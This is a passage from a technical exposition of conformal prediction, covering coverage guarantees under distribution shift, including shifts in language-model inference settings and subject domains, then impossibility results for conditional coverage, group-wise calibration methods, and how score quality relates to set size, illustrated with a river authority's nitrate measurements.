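Finally, the analyst may tune the procedure on the calibration set. Suppose an analyst uses the same 100 cases to compute thresholds for ten equally good scoring rules with unrelated errors, then keeps the rule with the lowest threshold because it gives the smallest sets. Each threshold alone has about 90% coverage on average, but the lowest of the ten has about 85%, or about 88.5% with 1,000 cases. Fitting a few constants to the calibration set is a milder version of the same problem. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the probabilities from a group of classifiers with two constants fitted to the calibration set, and evaluates the result on separate test data. A conformal threshold computed from that same calibration set would not have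 the exact guarantee, though fitting two constants probably lowers coverage only slightly if there are thousands of cases.

### A bound on the loss of coverage

Barber and colleagues proved a bound that needs no assumption about how the cases are distributed. Write Z for the whole sequence of n calibration cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ for the same sequence after the new case and the i-th calibration case have swapped places. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. Then

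P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − [d(Z, Z¹) + … + d(Z, Zⁿ)] / (n+1).

If the cases are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the usual guarantee returns.

The proof works by swapping the new case into each of the n+1 positions. In any data set, at most a fraction α of the scores can be above the cut-off, so if swapping did not change the distribution of the data, the new case's score would be above the cut-off with probability at most α. Each swap changes the probability of any event by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the data before and after the swap, and averaging over the positions gives the bound.

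For independent cases, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. Suppose the river authority's probe becomes fouled after calibration, and the standard deviation of its Gaussian errors grows by half. The nonconformity score is the size of the error, and its distributions before and after the fouling are 0.194 apart. The distance for each swap is therefore at most 2 × 0.194 − 0.194², or 0.35. Subtracting this from a 90% target leaves a guaranteed coverage of about 55%. The actual coverage with many calibration cases is 73%.

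Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, tighten the bound with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to scores at or below any one value. If all scores are independent and continuous and the calibration scores share one distribution, the loss of coverage is at most this distance. The distance is also 0.194 for the fouled probe, so coverage is at least 71%, close to the true figure. They also give an example in which the calibration scores are fixed, evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 and the new score is uniform on that interval. Every total variation distance is then 1, so the original bound guarantees nothing. But evenly spaced points closely approximate a uniform distribution, and with 100 of them Paul and Kuchibhotla guarantee 88.5% coverage for a slightly adjusted cut-off.

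The bound of Barber and colleagues can still be informative when the data are far from exchangeable. In one of their examples, the answer is 1 with probability 0.51 in even-numbered cases and 0.49 in odd-numbered ones. Over a long sequence the alternation is detectable, so no exchangeable distribution is close to the true one. But swapping two cases barely changes the distribution, so coverage falls by at most 4 percentage points. The bound also holds when distances are measured between sequences of scores, which are never farther apart than the raw data. A change in inputs that doesn't affect the scores therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee.

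An analyst can rarely calculate the bound because the distances depend on the distribution of the new case, whose answer nobody has seen. The bound also doesn't show whether coverage will be too low or too high. If somebody cleaned the probe, for example, its errors would shrink and the old threshold would cover more than 90%.

### Weighting by a likelihood ratio

Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the full guarantee under covariate shift. The method requires the likelihood ratio w(x), which is the probability of the input x among new cases divided by its probability among calibration cases.

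1. Compute w for each calibration input and for the new input.
2. Divide each of these values by their total, to get weights that add up to 1.
3. Sort the calibration scores and add up their weights from the smallest score upwards. The threshold is the score at which the sum first reaches 1 − α.
4. If the sum never gets there, the threshold is infinite, because the remaining weight belongs to the new case, whose score is unknown.

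This works because, under covariate shift, the n+1 cases in the bag are no longer equally likely to be the new one. Each case's probability of being the new one is proportional to its w, because cases with a high w are more typical of the new distribution.

Suppose floods account for 20% of the authority's past samples but will account for 50% of next year's. Then w is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a flood sample and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a calm one. Suppose also that two of the nine calibration samples, those with scores 1.6 and 4.1, came from floods. For a new calm sample, the values of w, including its own, add up to 10, so each flood sample has a weight of 25% and each calm sample 6.25%. The scores up to 2.6, the unweighted threshold, have a total weight of only 69%, so the threshold for 80% coverage rises to 4.1. A new flood sample has 21% of the weight itself, which leaves 79% for the nine calibration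 scores, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every concentration. Two flood samples are too few to support a useful 80% guarantee when half the cases are floods.

Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration case by w, the ratio of its input's probability density among new cases to its density during calibration. The coverage guarantee assumes that the relation between input and answer has not changed, that w is correct, and that every input possible among the new cases was also possible during calibration. Analysts usually have to estimate w. They can train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new inputs and use its odds that an input is new, since w only has to be correct up to a constant factor. This requires new inputs but not their answers.

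On the wing data, the true weights raised coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%, and estimated weights gave 91.0%. The test was favourable because it had only five inputs and a shift that logistic regression, one of the two classifiers, could represent exactly. The other classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave much longer intervals. Coverage also varied more across random splits than it does without a shift, because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which w is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Bounds that scale with the largest w are then as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller.

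### Down-weighting old cases

Barber and colleagues deal with changes of unknown form. The analyst gives each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1, and the new case a weight of 1, then computes a weighted threshold as before. The weights must be fixed in advance. They might shrink by 1% for every step back in time, for example. In the bound, the loss becomes

[w₁ d(Z, Z¹) + … + wₙ d(Z, Zⁿ)] / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

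so cases that differ a lot from the new one do little harm if their weights are small.

Suppose the authority collected three of its nine samples before the probe became fouled and six afterwards, and the new sample comes from the fouled probe. Without weights, coverage could fall short by up to 3 × 0.35/10, or 10.5 percentage points. Giving each of the three old samples a weight of 0.5 lowers this limit to 1.5 × 0.35/8.5, or 6.2 points. If the old samples have scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, the half weights also raise the 80% threshold from 2.6 to 4.1. Dropping the old samples removes the shortfall, but the remaining six are too few for a finite threshold at 90% coverage.

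With weights that shrink by 1% per step, an abrupt change costs at most 36.6 points of coverage if it happened 100 cases ago, and 4.9 points if it happened 300 cases ago. On the electricity data, with the same weights, the method recovered most of the missing coverage:

| Method | Coverage, real order | Interval width, real order | Coverage, shuffled | Interval width, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
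| No weights | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% | 0.639 |
| Weights in the threshold | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% | 0.652 |
| Weights in the threshold and the regression | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% | 0.663 |

The weighted regression tracked the drift better, so its intervals were 7% narrower than the unweighted ones despite their higher coverage. Because the weighting makes the fitted model depend on the order of the cases, Barber and colleagues first swap the new case's place in time with that of one randomly chosen case. This single swap makes the method computationally practical because it replaces the millions of reorderings in the general permutation test.

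They also predicted changes in the Democratic vote between 2016 and 2020, using 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict 1,957 counties elsewhere. Unweighted coverage was 74.3%. Coverage rose to 82.0% when they gave more weight to counties whose populations in 2016 resembled that of the county being predicted, and to 84.0% when they also weighted the regression, still short of the 90% target. Eastern counties may differ from western ones in ways that the census variables don't capture.

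If the data are exchangeable, fixed weights preserve the coverage guarantee and only make the intervals somewhat wider or more variable. Likelihood-ratio weights restore exact coverage under covariate shift, but they carry no guarantee if the estimated ratio is wrong, even when there is no shift.

### Adjusting the level online

In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method for cases that arrive one at a time, with each true answer becoming known before the next prediction. The analyst starts with an error rate α₁ equal to the target α, and after each case t sets

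αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a small step size. The next set uses the new rate. For a 10% target and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate by 0.045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.005.

The long-run error rate is close to the target for any sequence of data. When αₜ is below 0, the set contains every candidate and cannot miss, so αₜ rises. When αₜ is above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so αₜ falls. It therefore never moves more than 0.9 + γ from its starting value of 0.1. Its total movement after T cases is γ times the difference between the expected number of misses, 0.1 × T, and the actual number, so the observed error rate is within (0.9 + γ)/(γT) of 10%. With γ = 0.05, that is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 cases. With γ = 0.01, it is 9.1 points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 after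 10,000. A larger γ tightens this bound faster but makes the sets less stable. At γ = 0.05, three misses in a row at the start make the next set contain every candidate.

This method needs no assumption about the data, but it does need the true answers. The authority can use it if the laboratory analyses every sample, but not if the authority stops sending samples, which is when it would most want to rely on the prediction sets. The guarantee is also weaker, because it concerns the share of errors over a long run rather than the probability of error for any one case. At 90% coverage, a method that returned every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would also meet it.

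### Testing for a break

A conformal test martingale uses the same p-values to test for a break in exchangeability as the data arrive. Once a case's answer is known, the analyst computes the case's conformal p-value relative to all cases so far, breaking ties at random. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The analyst then bets against uniformity with imaginary money. For example, they could start with a capital of 1 and multiply it by 1.3 whenever the p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.7 whenever it is above. Under exchangeability, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected capital after each bet equals the capital before it. A process with this property is called a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. The analyst can therefore reject exchangeability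 at the 1% level if the capital reaches 100, and checking after every case does not inflate the error rate.

Suppose the probe becomes fouled when the authority already has a large archive. About 65% of the new p-values are then below 0.5, and the capital grows by nearly 5% per sample on average, typically reaching 100 after about 100 samples. In a real example, Barber and colleagues report that Vovk, Ivan Petej and Gammerman found in 2021 that drift in the electricity data violated exchangeability. Other researchers have used the same idea to build methods that locate when a change occurred.

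Capital that stays low doesn't show that the cases are exchangeable. The bet may be wrong for the break that occurred. If the probe became more accurate, for example, the p-values would rise and this bet would lose capital. Splitting the capital between bets in both directions would help, but no finite collection of bets covers every possible break. The change may also be too small or too recent for the bet to have gained much. Like online adjustment, the test requires laboratory results, so it covers only past cases whose answers are known, and the river could change with the next sample.

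### Language models under shift

Exchangeability can fail for language models even when neither the questions nor the trained model has changed. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice and classification tasks. They varied quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and temperature, which controls how strongly the model's probabilities favour its top answers. Operators often change both settings after calibration.

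The conformal guarantee assumes that the scorer stays fixed between calibration and prediction, so it may not hold if the model's temperature changes in between. For example, the nonconformity score might be 1 minus the probability the model gives an answer. Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two answers. If the right answer has a probability of 0.25 and its only rival 0.75, halving the temperature lowers the right answer's probability to 0.10 and raises its score from 0.75 to 0.90. A threshold of 0.8 calibrated at the old temperature would then exclude it.

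Doula and Mühlhäuser deployed the eight models with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5, and calibrated them for a 90% coverage target under 12 combinations of settings. The table shows coverage averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst of the other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
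| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (classifying encyclopedia entries) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth benchmark, about commands for mobile phones, the average effect was only a few points. The loss also depended heavily on the model. In a further experiment with 4-bit weights and several deployment temperatures, the worst calibration choice on DBpedia-14 gave 22% coverage for one model and 89% for another. Some mismatches raised coverage above the target, so the effect measured on one model is a poor guide to the effect on another.

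Pooling calibration data from all 12 settings still left coverage on MMLU-Pro at 68.6%. Calibrating separately under each setting and using the largest of the 12 thresholds restored 90% coverage in nearly all cases, but made the prediction sets larger. This method works only if the deployed setting is one of the 12. If the operator knows the setting in advance, calibrating under that setting alone is enough.

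Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, changed the questions instead. They calibrated each of 16 open models on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects from the exam benchmark MMLU. Every model's coverage was well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models fell below the target on more than half of all pairs.

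Lin and colleagues explain why likelihood-ratio weights, which seem suited to this problem, work badly on text. A prompt has so many dimensions that no classifier can estimate the ratio reliably. The calibration and test subjects may also differ so much that the new prompt takes nearly all the weight, and then the prediction set contains every answer. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) proposes a method for such problems that avoids estimating the ratio. Lin and colleagues still estimate it, but from 384 numbers that represent each prompt's meaning, and they replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight of any calibration prompt.

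The change raised median coverage for all 16 models, with the largest gains where ordinary conformal prediction had fallen furthest short. The sets grew only modestly. The method needs a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new subject, and its guarantee contains a loss term like the one in Barber and colleagues' bound. The loss is small if prompts with similar meanings have similar score distributions and the calibration set contains enough prompts close to the new ones. If a model is much worse at law than at history, for instance, a calibration set of history questions may contain few cases useful for estimating how high the scores on law questions will be.

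## Average coverage and coverage for the case at hand

Even when the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, coverage can be much lower for some inputs than for others. Suppose again that half of the river authority's samples come in calm weather and half during floods. A network predicts the mean nitrate concentration correctly for every sample, but the laboratory results scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 1 milligram per litre in calm weather and 3 in floods. If the nonconformity score is the size of the error, split conformal prediction with a 90% target and many calibration cases gives every sample an interval of ±3.85 milligrams per litre around its prediction. These intervals cover nearly all the calm samples but only 80% of the flood samples.

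The table compares it with two other bands that also have 90% coverage overall.

| Band | Calm: half-width | Calm: coverage | Flood: half-width | Flood: coverage | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width for every sample | 3.85 | almost 100% | 3.85 | 80% | 3.85 |
| Smallest average width | 2.04 | 96% | 4.22 | 84% | 3.13 |
| Same coverage for every sample | 1.64 | 90% | 4.93 | 90% | 3.29 |

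Only the last band has 90% conditional coverage. It is narrower on average than the constant band but about 5% wider than the narrowest one. The narrowest band comes from a single density cut-off and is narrower because it misses more floods. Tuning a method for small sets therefore does not tune it for even coverage.

Coverage can be much worse for some groups than it is on average. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) gives the example of a 5% error rate that averages 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that both groups may object to the figure of 5%. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. With 95% average coverage, the range could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they make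 up no more than 5% of all patients.

Coverage can vary across inputs even when the input carries no information about the answer. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, consider an input and an answer that are independent standard Gaussians. The smallest region that holds 90% of the pairs is a disc of radius 2.15. When the input is 0, the disc gives a prediction interval of ±2.15, which has 97% coverage. When the input is 2, the interval is ±0.78, which has 56% coverage. For inputs beyond ±2.15, the prediction set is empty. The sensible band is ±1.64 for every input, which gives 90% coverage at each one.

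### The impossibility theorem

Suppose that a method guarantees

P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for every distribution of the data and every possible input x. Now take any distribution, and any input that has probability zero by itself, as each exact value of a continuous measurement does. The theorem states that the expected size of the set at that input is at least 1 − α of the size of the whole answer space. With ten possible labels and a 90% target, the set must contain at least nine labels on average. If the answer can be any real number, the expected length is infinite.

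Vovk proved this for regression and classification, and Lei and Wasserman proved a version for regression in the same year. In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas derived it again from classical results about the power of tests. They point out that a method can match the bound without using data, by returning every possible answer with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise.

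Their proof changes the distribution at a single input. Suppose nitrate results always lie between 0 and 50 milligrams per litre, and the answer at one exact sensor reading x is changed to be spread evenly over that range, with everything else left the same. Since x has probability zero, the calibration set will practically never contain it, so the method receives the same data as before and returns the same sets. Its guarantee still requires 90% coverage at x. An evenly spread answer falls in a set with probability equal to the set's share of the range, so the set at x must take up at least 90% of the range on average, or 45 milligrams per litre. Since the method returns the same sets under the original distribution, its sets at x are just as large there. If answers have no upper limit, the same argument works for a range of any length, so no finite expected length is enough.

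Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove the theorem when coverage is required only at almost every input, so that single inputs of probability zero can be ignored. They pick any input x and any answer y, and suppose that each case is this pair with a tiny probability ε and otherwise comes from the original distribution. The input x now has positive probability and its answer is always y, so the set at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α. But 1,000 calibration cases include the added pair with probability at most 1,000ε. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the set must also contain y with probability at least 1 − α under the original distribution, and the same holds for every other answer.

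The theorem implies that a method that guarantees conditional coverage for every distribution must return enormous sets under every distribution with continuous inputs, so it cannot return narrow sets even when the distribution is smooth.

The theorem does not apply to inputs that have positive probability. If the only input were the name of one of four monitoring stations, the authority could calibrate each station separately. The theorem also does not apply to methods that make assumptions about the distribution. The textbook prediction interval from least-squares regression has exact conditional coverage at every input if the answer is a linear function of the inputs plus Gaussian noise of constant variance. In the flood example, that assumption about the noise is false.

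### Coverage on every large group

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve. It requires coverage of at least 1 − α on every group of inputs that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, coverage could fall below 95% only in groups that make up less than a tenth of all patients.

Ordinary conformal prediction can meet this requirement if the analyst raises the target to 1 − αδ, which is 99.5% here. At most 0.5% of patients then get a wrong range, and even if they all belong to the same tenth of the population, the error rate in that tenth is at most 5%. But if the errors are Gaussian, 99.5% intervals are 43% longer than 95% intervals. The method also needs at least 199 calibration cases to exclude any value. For groups as small as 1% of the population, the target is 99.95%, the intervals are 78% longer than 95% intervals,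 and the minimum is 1,999 cases.

Their main theorem is that no method can do much better. For continuous inputs, the expected length is at least the smallest value, over all c between 0 and 1, of

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ),

where L(p) is the shortest average length with which somebody who knew the distribution could achieve average coverage p. Setting c = 1 gives the 99.5% interval, and smaller values correspond to a longer interval that the method occasionally replaces with the empty set. For Gaussian errors of constant size, the smallest value is at c = 1, so the intervals must extend at least 2.81 standard deviations to either side, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval.

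This is because a guarantee for all groups of inputs also applies to groups chosen by their outcomes. Suppose all patients, past and future, come from a fixed list of a billion cases, no two with the same input. A data set of 1,000 patients from this list would look like one from the original distribution, because the chance of drawing any case twice is only about 0.05%. Since each input belongs to one case, the tenth of the list whose outcomes were furthest from the predictions is also a group of inputs, and the method must cover 95% of it. The method can therefore miss at most 0.5% of the whole list. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that requiring 95% coverage at all but a tenth of the inputs is essentially equivalent, so that doesn't help either.

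Average coverage limits how many inputs can have poor coverage. By Markov's inequality, if average coverage is 90%, at most a fifth of inputs can have coverage below 50%, and at most half can have coverage below 80%. The constant band in the flood example is close to this limit. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) develops bounds of this kind and uses the variance of conditional coverage to measure unevenness. If coverage averages 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points across inputs, Cantelli's inequality implies that at most 20% of inputs have coverage of 80% or less. But the standard deviation is hard to know. In the imaginary list, every input has a single answer, which the band either covers or misses, so the standard deviation is 30 points. Without further assumptions, a sample of ordinary size isn't enough to rule out such a case.

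Requiring coverage only on a restricted collection of groups can make the problem easier, but it may not help when the data have many dimensions. One such collection is balls, each containing all patients within some distance of a given point. Barber and colleagues measure how rich a collection is by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can separate in every possible way, which is d + 1 for balls in d dimensions. If a closely related version of this number is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of labelled cases, no method that is valid for all exchangeable data can improve on the bound above. With 100 cases, this applies to balls in 201 or more dimensions, and Lin and colleagues used 384 dimensions to represent a prompt.

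Useful intervals are possible if the VC dimension is much smaller than δn/log n. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every group that is large enough and give each input the largest threshold among the groups it belongs to. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) warn in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* that this method can be infeasible to compute and severely conservative.

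### Separate thresholds for groups chosen in advance

Often the analyst can name the groups that matter. Mondrian conformal prediction fixes these groups in advance and gives each its own threshold, so coverage holds within every group. The tree variant for simulators also gives each region its own threshold, but its regions are not fixed in advance. In the flood example, with many cases, Mondrian prediction gives ±1.64 in calm weather and ±4.93 in floods.

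Calibrating each group separately requires more calibration data, because each group needs at least 1/α − 1 cases of its own. The table uses the Beta distribution of coverage given one calibration set, applied to a single group with a 90% target.

| Calibration cases in the group | Standard deviation of the group's coverage | Total cases needed if the group is 1% of the population |
|---|---|---|
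| 9 | 9.0 points | 900 |
| 20 | 6.3 points | 2,000 |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 points | 100,000 |

Groups can also depend on the true label. In classification, the analyst can compare each candidate label's score only with the scores of calibration cases that have that label, which guarantees coverage for each true label separately. In Vovk's example of a spam filter, treating spam as genuine email does much less harm than the reverse, so a user might accept a 10% error rate for spam but only 1% for genuine email.

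As with the tree-based regions for simulators, the groups must not depend on the calibration scores. Mondrian groups also can't overlap, but a patient can be both a woman and under 25. The analyst could treat each combination of attributes as a group, but ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, and 90% coverage would require at least 9,216 calibration cases even if they were spread evenly.

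### Coverage over a class of reweightings

Gibbs and colleagues handle overlapping groups by writing conditional coverage in a different form. A method has exactly 1 − α coverage at almost every input if and only if

E[f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the set contains the answer and 0 otherwise. If f is 1 everywhere, the equation says that average coverage is 1 − α. If f is 1 for women and 0 for men, it says that coverage among women is 1 − α. More generally, a function f that is never negative describes a population in which each input has become more or less common in proportion to f(x). Since no useful method can satisfy the equation for every f, the analyst chooses a smaller class of functions, such as all weighted sums of the indicators of 20 overlapping groups.

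The method builds on the fact that the ordinary conformal threshold minimises a quantity called the pinball loss. This charges 1 − α for each unit by which a score exceeds the threshold and α for each unit by which it falls short. At a 90% target, an excess costs nine times as much as a shortfall, so the best threshold leaves about 10% of the scores above it. Gibbs and colleagues replace the single threshold with a function g(x) from the chosen class:

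1. For a candidate answer, compute its score and add it to the calibration scores.
2. Fit g to all n + 1 scores by minimising the total pinball loss.
3. Keep the candidate if its score is no higher than g at the new input.

For groups, g(x) is the sum of one fitted number for each group that x belongs to.

Raising g slightly for women only would lower the loss by 0.9 per unit of increase for each woman whose score is above g, and raise it by 0.1 per unit for each woman whose score is below g. At the minimum these changes must cancel, so about 10% of the women's scores lie above g. With the true answer filled in, the new case is one of the n + 1 cases in the fit and is exchangeable with the others, so if the new patient is a woman, her set contains the truth with about 90% probability.

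Coverage never falls below the target in any group, but it can be somewhat too high because scores exactly on g count as covered. If no two scores are equal, the excess in a group is at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share of the population. With 20 groups and 1,000 calibration cases, this limit is 4 percentage points for a group that makes up half of the population and 20 points for one that makes up a tenth. The 20-point limit is uninformative at a 90% target, where coverage can't be more than 10 points too high. A randomized version of the method makes coverage exact.

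An older approach by Jung and colleagues fits g once, to the calibration scores alone. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, its coverage was noticeably too low when the number of groups was 5–10% of the number of calibration cases, while the coverage of their own method stayed close to the target. But the older approach needs much less computation, because the newer one solves a separate optimisation problem for each new input. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) shows that the older approach also has a guarantee, which holds with high probability for the calibration set at hand. The possible shortfall in coverage grows roughly with the square root of the number of groups and shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration cases in the group. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method of this type can have a smaller error.

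The analyst has to choose the class of functions in advance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that this requires knowing precisely which shifts to expect, and that the stronger guarantee can make the sets larger. If the class is so rich that g has as many parameters as there are scores, g can pass through all of them, including the candidate's, so the set includes every candidate. Gibbs and colleagues avoid this by penalizing complicated functions. Coverage then differs from the target for some reweightings, but the method can estimate the difference for each one. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to overlapping groups that depend on both the input and the answer.

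### Scores that adapt to the input

The band in the flood example was constant because the score was the size of the error, which gives every interval the same length, as *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) points out. Dividing the error by the network's predicted standard deviation for each input would give 90% coverage in both kinds of weather, if the predicted standard deviations are right.

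Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) introduced in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, avoids assuming a shape for the distribution. For a 90% target, the analyst trains a model to predict two numbers for each input, low(x) and high(x), which should have 5% of answers below them and 5% above them respectively. The nonconformity score is the distance by which the answer falls outside this range,

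s(x, y) = max(low(x) − y, y − high(x)),

and it is negative if the answer is inside. The analyst computes the threshold λ from separate calibration cases, and the prediction set runs from low(x) − λ to high(x) + λ. A negative λ shortens intervals that were too long.

Coverage at each input depends on the model. Suppose the trained range is correct in calm weather (±1.64) but too narrow in floods (±3 instead of ±4.93). Without correction, it would cover 68% of flood samples. Calibration adds the same λ, about 0.93, to each side of every interval. This brings average coverage to 90%, but coverage is then 99% in calm weather and 81% in floods, which is hardly more even than with the constant band.

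With more data, the model may learn the right range. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) proved that, under additional assumptions, the intervals from this method and a similar one become as short as possible in large samples. In their experiments, the original method usually gave the shorter intervals. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain more generally that conformal prediction can inherit the conditional coverage of the model behind the score if that model is right, or becomes right as data accumulate, and that average coverage still holds if the model is wrong. This is a reason to put effort into the model even though the coverage guarantee does not require it.

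*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) contrasts such scores with methods that give more weight to calibration cases near the new input. These methods assume that nearby inputs have similar score distributions. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into small cells and calibrate each separately. If the distribution is smooth enough, coverage at each input approaches the target as the data grow and the cells shrink. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) derives a bound on coverage at one chosen input from a similar assumption about the cases near it.

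How much this helps depends on how similar the neighbours are to the new input. If the errors are Gaussian and their standard deviation among the neighbours is at most 10% lower than at the new input, a 90% threshold from many neighbours has at least 86% coverage there. But close neighbours become scarcer with more input variables. Dividing each of five sensor readings into ten intervals makes 100,000 cells, and the authority would need at least 900,000 laboratory results to get a finite 90% threshold in every cell.

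An analyst choosing among these methods will want to compare their conditional coverage. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) proposes a framework for this because no scalable, objective one existed. The simplest check is to measure coverage on fresh cases in each group that matters. This would have revealed the 80% coverage in floods, but only if someone had thought to separate the flood samples from the rest.

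## What valid coverage says about the quality of the scorer

Measured coverage, whether overall or group by group, is very weak evidence about the quality of the scorer. Even the random scores that Angelopoulos and Bates consider give 90% coverage, and they only make the sets larger. If the river authority's nitrate results always lie between 0 and 50 milligrams per litre, these sets span 45 milligrams per litre on average.

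If the authority measures 90% coverage on fresh samples, it has evidence that the cases are exchangeable and that the code works. It would get the same figure with the best possible network, so the figure does not show how good its own network is. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a set containing every label has full coverage. They also note that conformal prediction puts no formal restriction on the score, so the usefulness of the sets depends on how informative the score is. For this reason, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, first require a procedure to have valid coverage and then compare the valid procedures by the expected length of their sets.

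### Stretching the scores

Conformal sets depend only on the order of the scores, so applying one strictly increasing function to all of them leaves every set unchanged. The vendor's software reported every density ten times too high, which was harmless because the ratios between densities stayed the same. Other increasing functions change those ratios, and with them the strength of evidence the model implies.

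Suppose the authority wants to know whether a spill came from a farm or a factory. Readings after farm spills are Gaussian with mean 5, readings after factory spills are Gaussian with mean 7, and both have a standard deviation of 1. For a reading of 5, the log likelihood is 2 higher for a farm than for a factory, so the likelihood ratio is e², or about 7. If the two sources are equally common, the probability that the spill came from a farm is 88%.

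A second model multiplies every log likelihood by ten. The likelihood ratio becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the farm's guilt looks certain. A network could easily make this error, because learning a standard deviation of 0.32 instead of 1 would produce the same log likelihoods, apart from a constant.

To build conformal sets, the authority scores each candidate source by the negative log likelihood of the reading and calibrates a threshold on past spills whose source it knows. For a reading of 5, the farm's score is 0.92 and the factory's is 2.92, so with a threshold of 2.6 the set contains only the farm. With the stretched model, both scores and the threshold are ten times as large, so the set again contains only the farm. The two models also give the same set for every other spill, so neither more calibration data nor a comparison of coverage or set sizes can distinguish them. Their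 thresholds differ, but someone who receives only the sets doesn't see the thresholds.

The function has to be the same for all cases. Temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens a classifier's probabilities with a single constant, meets this condition when there are two labels but may not when there are three or more. For example, halving the temperature leaves a label's probability at 0.5 if one other label also has 0.5, but raises it from 0.5 to 0.67 if two other labels have 0.25 each. Labels that had equal scores can therefore end up with different ones, which can change the prediction sets.

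In practice, temperature scaling seems to do little to shrink prediction sets. Heiss and colleagues applied it to the averaged predictions of groups of language models on 12 text-classification data sets. It improved the log loss (the negative log score) but rarely reduced the size of the prediction sets. It had no effect on two measures of how well the models separate cases they get right from cases they get wrong. Their own method also adjusts how much the models in a group disagree, which changes the ordering of the cases. It cut the log loss by up to 15% and the set size by up to 20% at the same coverage.

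### Which methods are valid, and which has the smallest sets

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas prove in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that any method with valid coverage for all exchangeable data is conformal prediction with some score. Choosing conformal prediction therefore doesn't rule out any method with distribution-free coverage. Earlier authors had proved versions of the theorem, and the new proof derives it from the classical theory of hypothesis testing.

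Suppose a method has at least 80% coverage for every exchangeable distribution. Any ten samples put in random order are exchangeable, so the method can miss the last sample in at most 20% of the orders. Let an order's score be 1 if the method misses its last sample and 0 otherwise. When the method misses, at most 20% of the orders score as high, so the permutation test rejects the last sample. When the method doesn't miss, every order scores at least as high, so the p-value is 1 and the test accepts. The test therefore reproduces the method exactly. If the method ignores the order of the known cases, this is ordinary full conformal prediction with a symmetric score. Otherwise it is the general permutation version.

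The theorem doesn't cover methods that are valid only under narrower assumptions, such as a credible interval that relies on the model being correct. Its proof requires validity for all exchangeable data, not just for independent draws. Within this scope, the theorem implies that a good valid method differs from a useless one only in its score.

Another theorem in the same paper identifies the best score when the cases are independent draws from a distribution whose conditional density of the answer given the input, p(y | x), is positive everywhere. Among all methods that are valid for exchangeable data, conformal prediction with the score 1/p(y | x) gives the smallest sets on average, with a little randomization to make coverage exactly on target.

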